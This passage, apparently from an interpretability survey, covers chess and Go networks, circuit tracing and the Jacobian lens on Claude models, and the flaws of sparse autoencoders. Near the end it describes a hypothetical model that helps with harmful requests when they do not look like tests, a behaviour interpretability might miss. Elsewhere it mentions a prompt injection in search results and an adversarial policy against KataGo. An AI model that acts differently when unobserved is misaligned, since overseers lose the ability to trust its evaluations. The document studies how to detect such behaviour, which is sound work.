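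The researchers think that a general preference for safe play, which makes sense in most games, overrides the solution. To test this, they calculated a change in the activations that would make the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, and added it in the second-to-last layer. With this change, the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, and the network solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles in the larger set.

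This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but it may not explain all of the recovery. With the same change, the network also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Winning moves in puzzles are sacrifices unusually often, so making the network more aggressive should improve its results even where there is no discarded answer to restore. The team has not traced how the network implements the preference.

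Forgotten puzzles show why finding an algorithm inside a network is not enough to predict its decisions. Someone who had found the look-ahead mechanism and confirmed that it was following the winning line would have wrongly expected Leela's network to play the winning move. The full engine solves many of these puzzles with enough search, so the search procedure, which people can read, corrects some of the errors of a network they cannot.

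### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues looked for concepts that people already had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find concepts new to people and teach them to some of the world's best players.

In a given position, AlphaZero's search rates one line of play above the others. The team looked for a direction in the network's activations along which the top-rated line scored at least as high as the weaker lines at every step. Such a direction might represent a goal of AlphaZero's play. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the condition. They also kept as many of the numbers in each direction at zero as possible, so that each direction would represent a single idea.

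Directions found this way are not necessarily useful or new, so the team tested whether another AI system could learn each concept from example positions and then play similar positions better. They also compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters and kept only the concepts that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games.

In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to prepare an attack on the other side of the board. The plan gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that such labels oversimplify.

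Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. They first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions and tried again. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves after the teaching. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and acknowledge that it was small. With only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from learning particular concepts and how much from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

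Even so, the experiment suggests that a person can learn from a network without fully understanding how it works. The grandmasters learned from examples, much as the network had, without anyone having to put the concepts into words. They got better at finding some of AlphaZero's moves, but this does not mean that they or the researchers could explain how the network computes them.

### An unexpected weakness in Go

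Strong programs for the board game Go also combine search with a large network, and the best play far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest open-source Go programs. It won most of their games, even though human amateurs could beat it.

The attacking program's most effective strategy is to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't defend it until too late. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat KataGo without help from a computer. It also worked against other superhuman Go programs, and giving KataGo much more time to search did not remove the weakness.

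KataGo's developers had not foreseen this, although they could read its search code and had watched it play many games. Ordinary games are a poor test for such a weakness because a competent opponent would notice the danger and save the ring, so strong players have little reason to try the strategy. Wang and colleagues discovered it by training an opponent to find ways to beat KataGo, not by working out how the network evaluates positions. To predict the failure from the network's internals, someone would have needed to know how it decides whether a group of stones is safe, and to recognise that this method fails when the group forms a ring.

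## What has been traced inside large language models?

Researchers who studied Othello-GPT knew the state of the board after every move, so they could check whether the network represented it. Jenner and colleagues knew the winning line in each of their chess puzzles. Researchers have no such known answers to check a language model against. If someone asks a model what a doctor should ask a patient next, several answers may be reasonable, and no rule determines what the model should represent in its middle layers. Researchers can train a probe to detect a particular concept, but they have to guess the concept first.

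A single decision can also take much longer in a language model. Leela's network chooses a move in one pass through its layers, but a language model needs one pass for every token it writes. A token is a word or part of a word. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a model might receive "unhappiness" as "un", "h" and "appiness". Each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so an answer that follows several pages of written reasoning may depend on thousands of passes.

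In March 2025 Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which does not require researchers to guess the concepts in advance. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain the method and test it on a small research model with 18 layers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

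### How circuit tracing works

The method starts with a dictionary of features like the one a sparse autoencoder learns. In the earlier example of superposition, a network stored dogs as the pair of activations (1, 0), tax law as (−0.5, 0.87) and red as (−0.5, −0.87). A text about a tax on dogs might produce the pair (0.5, 0.87), which is one part dogs plus one part tax law. But two parts dogs, two parts tax law and one part red give exactly the same pair, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. The training of a sparse autoencoder settles such cases by penalising active features. It reduces the sum of two quantities:

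error in rebuilding the activations + penalty for active features

Both combinations rebuild the activations perfectly, but the first has a lower penalty. The autoencoder also has to learn the three directions from activations on a large amount of text. Researchers then name each feature by reading passages in which it is active.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how they change from one layer to the next. To study those changes, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used a related network called a transcoder. Each layer of a transformer usually has two parts. The attention mechanism moves information between tokens, so that "bat" loses its association with animals if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. A block of neurons then processes the information at each token. The transcoder receives the same input as this block and learns to reproduce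 its output using only a few active features. In Anthropic's version, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which only around a hundred are active at each token.

The researchers then build a replacement model by substituting these features for the original model's neurons and keeping its attention mechanism. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of tests. The tests were fairly hard because the team used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

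To study one prompt, researchers correct the replacement model's mistakes. They measure how far its activations differ from the original model's at each point, add the missing amounts as "error nodes", and make the attention mechanism behave exactly as it did in the original. The replacement then produces the same output as the original for that prompt. However, nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the two models may reach that output in different ways.

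With the attention fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. Each feature that feeds into it contributes its own activation multiplied by the weight that connects the two. In an invented example, a feature for Texas has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.8 to a feature that makes the model say "Austin". A feature for naming capitals has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5, and an error node adds 0.4. The total is 2.4 + 1.0 + 0.4 = 3.8, of which Texas supplies 63%. The same calculation then shows what activated the Texas feature, and so on back to the words of the prompt. An error node can't be traced back any further, because nothing in the diagram feeds into it.

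Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A program removes the least influential parts. What is left typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand. For example, several features related to Texas become a single box in a diagram.

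The diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppress or activate groups of features in the original model and observe its output. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

### The capital of the state that contains Dallas

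Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. In the diagram for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested these steps on the original model:

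| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the features for Dallas | The features for Texas weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Replace the features for Texas with those for California | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The team found the features for California by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. They also tried places that are not US states. These needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a circuit for states.

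The change to "Sacramento" is good evidence for the intermediate step, because having only memorised "Dallas" and "Austin" together would not explain why the model names the capital of California. But the diagram also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut and the two-step route at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues found several such parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied.

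### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The researchers could easily have guessed the intermediate step in the Dallas example, but they were wrong about how the model writes poetry. They gave it a first line that ended in "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to choose each word as it went along and look for a rhyme only at the end.

The diagram showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they activated a feature for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green", which made sense but no longer rhymed. The same intervention at other points in the poem did not change the final word.

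The features for "rabbit" also influenced earlier words in the line. They activated features that lead to comparisons such as "like a". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose a different word at that point to lead up to "habit".

The team tried the intervention on 25 other poems, activating features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. In 70% of cases, the next line ended with the chosen word. One poem began with a line about moonlight, and the model's original second line ended in "night". After the intervention, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

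These results show that the model can choose a final word early and write towards it, but not that it always does. The team found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned ahead, or the dictionary may have lacked the right features.

### A medical diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues also described to the model a 32-year-old patient who was 30 weeks pregnant. She had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked the model to pick one other symptom to ask her about, and it chose visual disturbances.

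This question makes sense because the description suggests preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect vision. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, but features for it were active inside the model. Features for pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by those for high blood pressure and then those for the other symptoms. The model also activated features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which are another possible explanation.

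When the team suppressed the features for preeclampsia, the features for its other symptoms became inactive too. The model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. This is the result one would expect from the diagram if the model was choosing its question to check for preeclampsia.

The case was easy, with textbook symptoms, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that it does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert. They had less success with a 45-year-old man with fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles. The model recommended asking about chest pain, which would help distinguish heart failure from a sudden blockage of blood to the heart. Features for both conditions were active, but the diagram showed only weak connections from the man's symptoms to the features for a blockage, so the team could not tell whether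 the model had compared the two conditions. It might have recommended the question for another reason, such as the danger of missing a blockage. A doctor who saw only the model's answer and its sensible written explanation would not have noticed this gap.

### What circuit tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are among these successes, and even they explain only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The researchers call the examples "existence proofs" because each shows that a mechanism operates in a particular context, but not how common it is.

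The work is also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can often see the main mechanism within ten minutes and the overall picture within one or two hours, but testing these findings can take longer. Training the dictionary requires substantial additional resources, although researchers can reuse it for many prompts.

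Error nodes can hide the most interesting part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written in scrambled capitals and misspelled words, for password-stealing software. The model refused, and features related to refusal were active. But nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not tell how the model had recognised the request.

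Another serious limitation is that the method records what information moved between tokens, but not why the attention mechanism moved it. The team asked the model when the Second World War ended and offered three dates, with 1945 as option B. The model answered "B", but the diagram showed only that a feature active on the text after the letter B led it to say "B". The diagram didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct date. On further investigation, the team found three features that seem to mark the correct option in a multiple-choice question, but they could only guess how the model uses them. They suspect that attention is crucial for a wide variety of prompts, which their diagrams do little to explain.

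By default, the diagrams also show only active features, although inactive ones may matter just as much. When Lindsey and colleagues asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of such a person. Features that represent being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model answers the same question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know which of the 30 million features were suppressed. The team found the suppressed features by comparing the two prompts.

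The team could make the model invent a sport for Batkin, in one case chess, by activating features for known answers. But activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make it refuse to answer about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations. The team concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

The features may not match the concepts people have in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and looked for a feature that was active in all of them. They found none, because the dictionary had split the concept into many narrower features. Grouping features by hand makes up for this, but it depends on the researchers' judgement. Researchers still dispute whether the resulting diagrams accurately describe the original model.

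### Reading the words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, a quicker way to read activations that does not require a learned dictionary of features (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). For each token in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that token, immediately or later in the text.

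To find these directions, the team calculated how a tiny change to the activations in one layer would affect the activations in the last layer, at the same token and at later ones. A table of such rates of change is called a Jacobian matrix. The effect depends partly on the text. In a sentence about legs, for example, a direction for spiders might make the model say "eight", but this would not happen in a sentence about webs. The team therefore averaged the matrices over 1,000 texts:

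J = average of (change in last-layer activations / change in activations at this layer)

The averaging leaves mainly general tendencies, such as a tendency to say "spider". To read the activations h, the team multiplies them by J and then by W, the matrix the model uses to turn its last-layer activations into a score for each token. Apart from a rescaling step, the scores are WJh, and the highest-scoring tokens are the lens's reading. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J. It gives similar results near the end of the network but is less reliable in earlier layers.

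The team mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main experiments on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". It answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The team then swapped the amounts of activation along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and left everything else the same. For example, amounts of 5 and 1 would become 1 and 5. After the swap, the model answered "6".

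They also repeated the poetry experiment in a new form. Asked to add a rhyming line to "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the team replaced it with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the word before the rhyme changed as well. This supports the earlier finding about planning with a different method and a newer model, although both results come from the same company.

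On 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as the one about spiders, the exchange produced the expected answer in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The team also exchanged the answers themselves, to check whether the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8" and so changed the answer directly. Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls its number of legs.

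### A small part of the activations

Typically, around 25 of the lens's directions are active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. The team tested whether this small part has a special role.

The researchers first found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging the activations from several prompts that implied the concept. They then split each direction into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part made up only about 10% to 15% of the direction. Swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When the researchers also kept the readable part from changing in response, swapping the remainder produced the expected answer in only 6% of questions.

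But the model does not need this readable part for everything. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the team swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" while it read the question that followed. It answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have been using information about the language that the swap had not affected.

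The team also suppressed the ten strongest directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on ordinary multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a review is positive or negative hardly changed. The lens may therefore show the intermediate steps of some answers but miss most of the processing behind others.

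Gurnee and colleagues compare the readable part to the global workspace, a theory from neuroscience in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. If the comparison is right, the same direction should work in many tasks. The team replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the correct answers for China. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement produced the expected answer only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

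Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presents the comparison to a general audience. The paper itself takes no position on whether models have subjective experience, and notes that a transformer lacks some features of the brain that are important to the theory. The lens also gives only an incomplete reading of a model's workspace. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, although the team has developed extensions for longer phrases. In roughly the first third of the layers, its readings are mostly noise, and the team cannot be sure whether those layers contain no workspace content or the lens fails to detect it.

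### From activations to sentences

Given a list of words such as "spider" and "legs", a person still has to work out what the activations mean. Other researchers have tried to make a language model do this, and Barez and colleagues cover two such methods in their survey. In Patchscopes, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another, where the prompt asks the model to describe them. For LatentQA, they train a language model further to answer questions about activations in ordinary sentences, such as whether the original model has treated a user as a child.

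These sentences are easier to read than a diagram, but a language model can write a plausible description that is wrong. Researchers can test such a method by putting a known concept into the activations and checking whether the description mentions it. Gurnee and colleagues ran a related experiment in which a model had to describe its own activations. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, then activated a direction such as the one for "lightning" while it read the message. In most trials, the model named the right concept when asked what it had detected but did not mention it elsewhere in its reply.

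This is encouraging because the team knew the right answer. Nobody knows the right answer for ordinary activations, so researchers need other evidence that a description is correct. For example, they could change the activations to match a different description and check whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

### Long reasoning and agents

A circuit diagram explains how a model chose one token. An early mistake in a long piece of reasoning may affect an answer thousands of words later, so a full explanation would have to connect many such diagrams. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that tracing reasoning of this length would require improving both the method and the way people make sense of its results, perhaps with AI's help.

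The Jacobian lens is easier to apply to long texts because, once researchers have calculated its matrices, they can quickly read the activations at every token. This could make it useful for studying agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as searching the internet or running programs. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 read search results containing a prompt injection, meaning text that someone had planted to make the model follow their instructions. The lens showed that the model had recognised the text as a prompt injection. Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens in safety tests. But a series of readings does not show how one step led to the next, or why an agent took a particular action.

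When the team suppressed the readable part of Sonnet 4.5's activations, the model did much better on school mathematics problems if it could write out its working than if it had to answer immediately. The team thinks the model stores intermediate results in the text instead of in its activations. That would make long calculations harder to trace, because researchers would have to follow information from the activations into the text, and back into the activations when the model rereads it.

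### Can outsiders repeat the work?

Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so outside researchers cannot repeat the Dallas, poetry or diagnosis interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They can examine the interactive diagrams published with the papers, but these come from Anthropic's own analysis. For the July 2026 paper, Anthropic also published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, with contributions from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. Outside commentators can test the paper's argument, but their commentary cannot replace an independent experiment on the same model.

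Outsiders can apply the methods to models with public weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free software library that produces circuit diagrams for several popular open models. On Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research, people can explore the diagrams and view Jacobian lens readings for open models. *J-Space*, an article on the website of the AI company Hugging Face, uses one of these models to reproduce a small example from the July 2026 paper.

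Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 provides sparse autoencoders and transcoders for the company's open Gemma 3 models, which saves outside researchers much of the cost of training their own. Barez and colleagues have released code examples that reproduce important findings from the field. With these tools, other researchers can find out whether an open model plans its rhymes or works out the state before the capital. But a different result would not prove Anthropic wrong about Claude, since even the small networks trained on modular addition used different methods.

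## Are the explanations true of the network they describe?

Outsiders can repeat an experiment exactly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Anyone who repeated Jonas and Kording's analysis of the games processor would find that the same transistors seemed to track the screen's brightness. Several teams have therefore tested interpretability methods on cases where they knew the right answer or knew there was nothing to find.

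### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to match the photographs. A scanner measures so many places that a few will match almost anything by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

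*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar artefacts in research on neural networks. The researchers gave BERT, an early language model, random parameters, so it had learned nothing. They trained probes on its activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and the probes did better than guessing. This works because each word still enters the network as its own list of numbers. Random layers scramble the list, but a probe can learn which scrambled patterns tend to go with bad reviews.

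The researchers therefore recommend comparing a trained network with random versions of itself. If they train the same kind of probe on B random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 7 out of 100 random networks did as well as the trained one, p would be 8/101, or about 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05. In the actual test with 100 random networks, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing at judging reviews, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks on grammatical categories. On a different model, probes for the latitude and longitude of places passed the test in the final layers. Garg's floor for the Othello probes served much the same purpose.

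Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. They produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to name, so researchers usually ask a language model to describe each one. They then test whether a language model can use the description to pick out the words that activate the feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random parameters. In many cases, the features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models.

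However, the features from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words, in every layer. In trained networks, the features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A feature that is active whenever the word "bank" appears can be described easily and perhaps accurately, but the description reveals nothing about what the network learned. Heap and colleagues also point to earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Their result shows that a high score doesn't prove an explanation is good, but many of the features from trained networks may still be real.

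### Eighty-five circuits for one task

Even when a network has clearly learned something, more than one explanation may fit it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the team could list and test all its possible circuits.

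There are several ways for a network to compute whether exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It could check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then answer 1 if only the first check succeeds. Or it could check whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right input is 1, then answer 1 if either check succeeds. Both procedures give the right answer for all four possible pairs of inputs.

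The team tested each circuit by removing everything outside it, and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. On average, they found 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps that were consistent with the activations. They also started from two candidate procedures and searched for neurons that matched the steps. Interventions confirmed both procedures perfectly, in a total of 159 different places.

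The median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. When the team searched from the procedures instead, fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one match. Choosing the simplest explanation did not resolve the ambiguity either.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting even if they describe the same procedure carried out by different neurons. The number of explanations also fell when a network had to compute up to four functions at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. A large language model has to do far more than four things, but the team found no sign that size by itself solves the problem. In a network they trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

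### Dictionaries that change from run to run

Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, so researchers usually start from a learned dictionary of features, which depends partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders to learn dictionaries from the same activations of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, changing only the random starting values. Each dictionary had about 131,000 features, and only 30% of them were the same from one run to another. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that people should not treat it as a complete list of the features the model uses.

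The training method can also distort the features. Barez and colleagues include splitting and absorption among the known failures. In splitting, the dictionary divides one feature into many narrower ones, as it did with the missing feature for "during". Absorption happens when one concept always accompanies another, as "US state" accompanies "Texas".

Suppose a model represents "US state" as the activations (1, 0) and whatever is special about Texas as (0, 1), so a text about Texas gives (1, 1). An autoencoder can rebuild (1, 1) from these two features, using an amount of 1 of each. If the training penalty is the sum of the amounts, the penalty is 2. A single feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds the same pair with an amount of 1.41, so the penalty is lower. Training therefore favours a Texas feature that includes the concept of a state. The separate state feature is then active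 for Ohio and Utah but not for Texas. A researcher who reads a sample of the texts that activate it will probably label it "US states", which is wrong for Texas.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured how much an autoencoder can miss. They made artificial activations by adding together about 20 features at a time from a known list of 3,200, then trained four types of autoencoder to recover the list. In the more realistic version of the test, where some features were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

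The team compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones on activations from a real language model. In one restricted version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting direction. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for how well a language model could describe their features, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones. On a test of editing what the model knows, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that the features are the model's own. The result doesn't show that training teaches an autoencoder nothing, because directions that stay close to their starting points can still move a little.

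It is also unclear which type of autoencoder to trust. TopK autoencoders did best on the artificial data, but on real models Paulo and Belrose found them less consistent from run to run than an older type.

### The same answer by another route

Circuit tracing adds another reason for doubt, because its diagrams describe a replacement model. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting, where many different algorithms produce the same ordered list. A transcoder that reproduces a network's outputs may likewise have learned a different way of producing them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that matching outputs tests behaviour, even though the aim was to get beyond behaviour. Such a test can distinguish two mechanisms only if their outputs differ on an input that researchers try.

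This matters most when researchers are looking for deception. Suppose a model checks whether a request is harmful and whether it looks like a test, and refuses only if both are true. A replacement model has learned the simpler procedure of refusing every harmful request.

| Request | Looks like a test? | Original model | Replacement model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Yes | Helps | Helps |
| Harmful | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |
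| Harmless | No | Helps | Helps |
| Harmful | No | Helps | Refuses |

If every harmful request the researchers try looks like a test, the two models give identical answers. The researchers could examine every part of the replacement and correctly report that it contains no check for tests, but they would be wrong to conclude that the original contains none.

With circuit tracing, some of the missing computation might end up in the error nodes, but nobody can interpret those. Intervening on the original model would not help much either, because the researchers have no feature for "looks like a test" to intervene on. The dictionary may well lack one if the concept is rare, since the autoencoders Korznikov and colleagues tested mostly missed rare features. Researchers can therefore use a diagram to find a mechanism and then confirm it in the original model, but the absence of a deceptive mechanism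 from the diagram is only weak evidence that the model has none.

Even when the replacement model gives the same output as the original, it can misrepresent how the original computed it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy network of logical steps, whose true circuit the researchers knew, to test the kind of transcoder that Anthropic used. When the network took several steps in sequence, the transcoder could replace them with a sum of single steps. The transcoder's design makes this easy, because a feature in an early layer can contribute directly to the output of every later layer. Training also favors it, because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than a chain of two.

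This casts some doubt on the shortcut from Dallas to Austin that Lindsey and colleagues reported, because a transcoder might produce that direct connection by skipping a step. The route through Texas has better support, since the team confirmed it by intervening on the original model.

Replacement models vary widely in how closely they match their originals. The match was 50% for Anthropic's 18-layer model, while *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, although on a different set of prompts. A replacement model can also imitate each part of the original closely and still differ from it as a whole. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares transcoders with replacements that keep only the most active of the original neurons. The transcoders reproduced the output of each block of neurons about as well as some of these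 simpler replacements, but the predictions of a full model built with transcoders differed much more from the original's.

Researchers can also check more directly whether a replacement reaches its answers by the same route as the original. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), researchers compared replacements with the original's internal activations as well as its answers. They also tested versions with only some of the layers replaced. If later replacement layers had been making up for the mistakes of earlier ones, these partial replacements should sometimes have done worse than the full one. They never did, which suggests that each replacement layer approximates the layer it replaced. This makes a completely different route less likely on the tested texts, but it can't reveal a mechanism that none of those texts would activate.

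### How should researchers judge an explanation?

A single score is easy to satisfy with a bad explanation, so Barez and colleagues want researchers to judge each one on all five of the survey's criteria, which they call dimensions:

| Dimension | What researchers check |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether changing a part of the network has as large an effect as the explanation implies |
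| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified parts account for |
| Stability | Whether the findings survive a new random start, slightly different settings or a reworded prompt |
| Causal validity | Whether the behaviour fails without the identified parts and survives with them alone, and whether changing them leaves other behaviour intact |
| Human interpretability | Whether people agree on what the explanation means and can use it to predict or correct the model |

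The survey proposes formulas for each. One measure of completeness replaces a model's activations with the version that a dictionary can rebuild and calculates

share recovered = (error after deletion − error after rebuilding) / (error after deletion − normal error)

If the model's error is normally 2, rises to 10 when researchers delete the activations, and is 2.8 when they use the dictionary's reconstruction instead, the dictionary removes 7.2 of the 8 points of added error, or 90%. This can't be the only test, because the artificial features show that an autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well while missing most of the features that make them up.

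Barez and colleagues also ask researchers to compare every method with simple alternatives, such as random directions, and to report failures as well as successes. They complain that papers often present selected examples. They admit that their formulas are not the only reasonable ones, that any pass mark is somewhat arbitrary, and that testing all five dimensions may require too many resources for large studies.

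Human interpretability is especially slow to measure because it requires people. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports a psychophysical study in which people saw images that activated a unit of a vision network strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. People found the units of larger networks no easier to interpret than those of smaller ones. This result is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns single units in the vision networks of the time. Much of the field has since turned to learned features and uses language models as the judges, which brings back the problem that random networks can score well.

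Several public benchmarks let researchers compare methods on the same tasks. MIB tests whether a method finds the circuits and intermediate variables behind a behaviour, and AxBench tests whether it can steer a model towards a chosen concept. SAEBench combines several tests of autoencoders. RAVEL tests whether a method can locate a concept precisely enough to change it. For example, an edit might make a model place Paris in Japan without changing anything else it says about the city.

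In a test like RAVEL, researchers know what the model should say after a successful edit but not the mechanism by which it normally reaches its answer, so a method can pass without finding that mechanism. The handicapped autoencoders in the study by Korznikov and colleagues did about as well on RAVEL as ordinary ones. To test methods against a mechanism they fully understand, researchers still rely largely on artificial data and toy networks, which may be easier or harder to explain than a language model.

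### What can interventions settle?

The usual reply to these doubts is that researchers don't rely on labels and diagrams alone, but also intervene on the original model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of how an intervention can mislead. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. If researchers delete A, the output is still right because of B, so they might conclude that B alone produces it. If they delete B instead, they might conclude the same about A.

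The researchers then set A to 1 while the input is 0. The network outputs 1, but someone who believes that only B matters would have predicted 0. Setting B to 1 instead refutes the view that only A matters, so only the explanation that includes both neurons fits both results. The researchers knew in advance which interventions would distinguish between the explanations. In a large network, where backup routes may operate only in some contexts, finding the right intervention is an unsolved problem.

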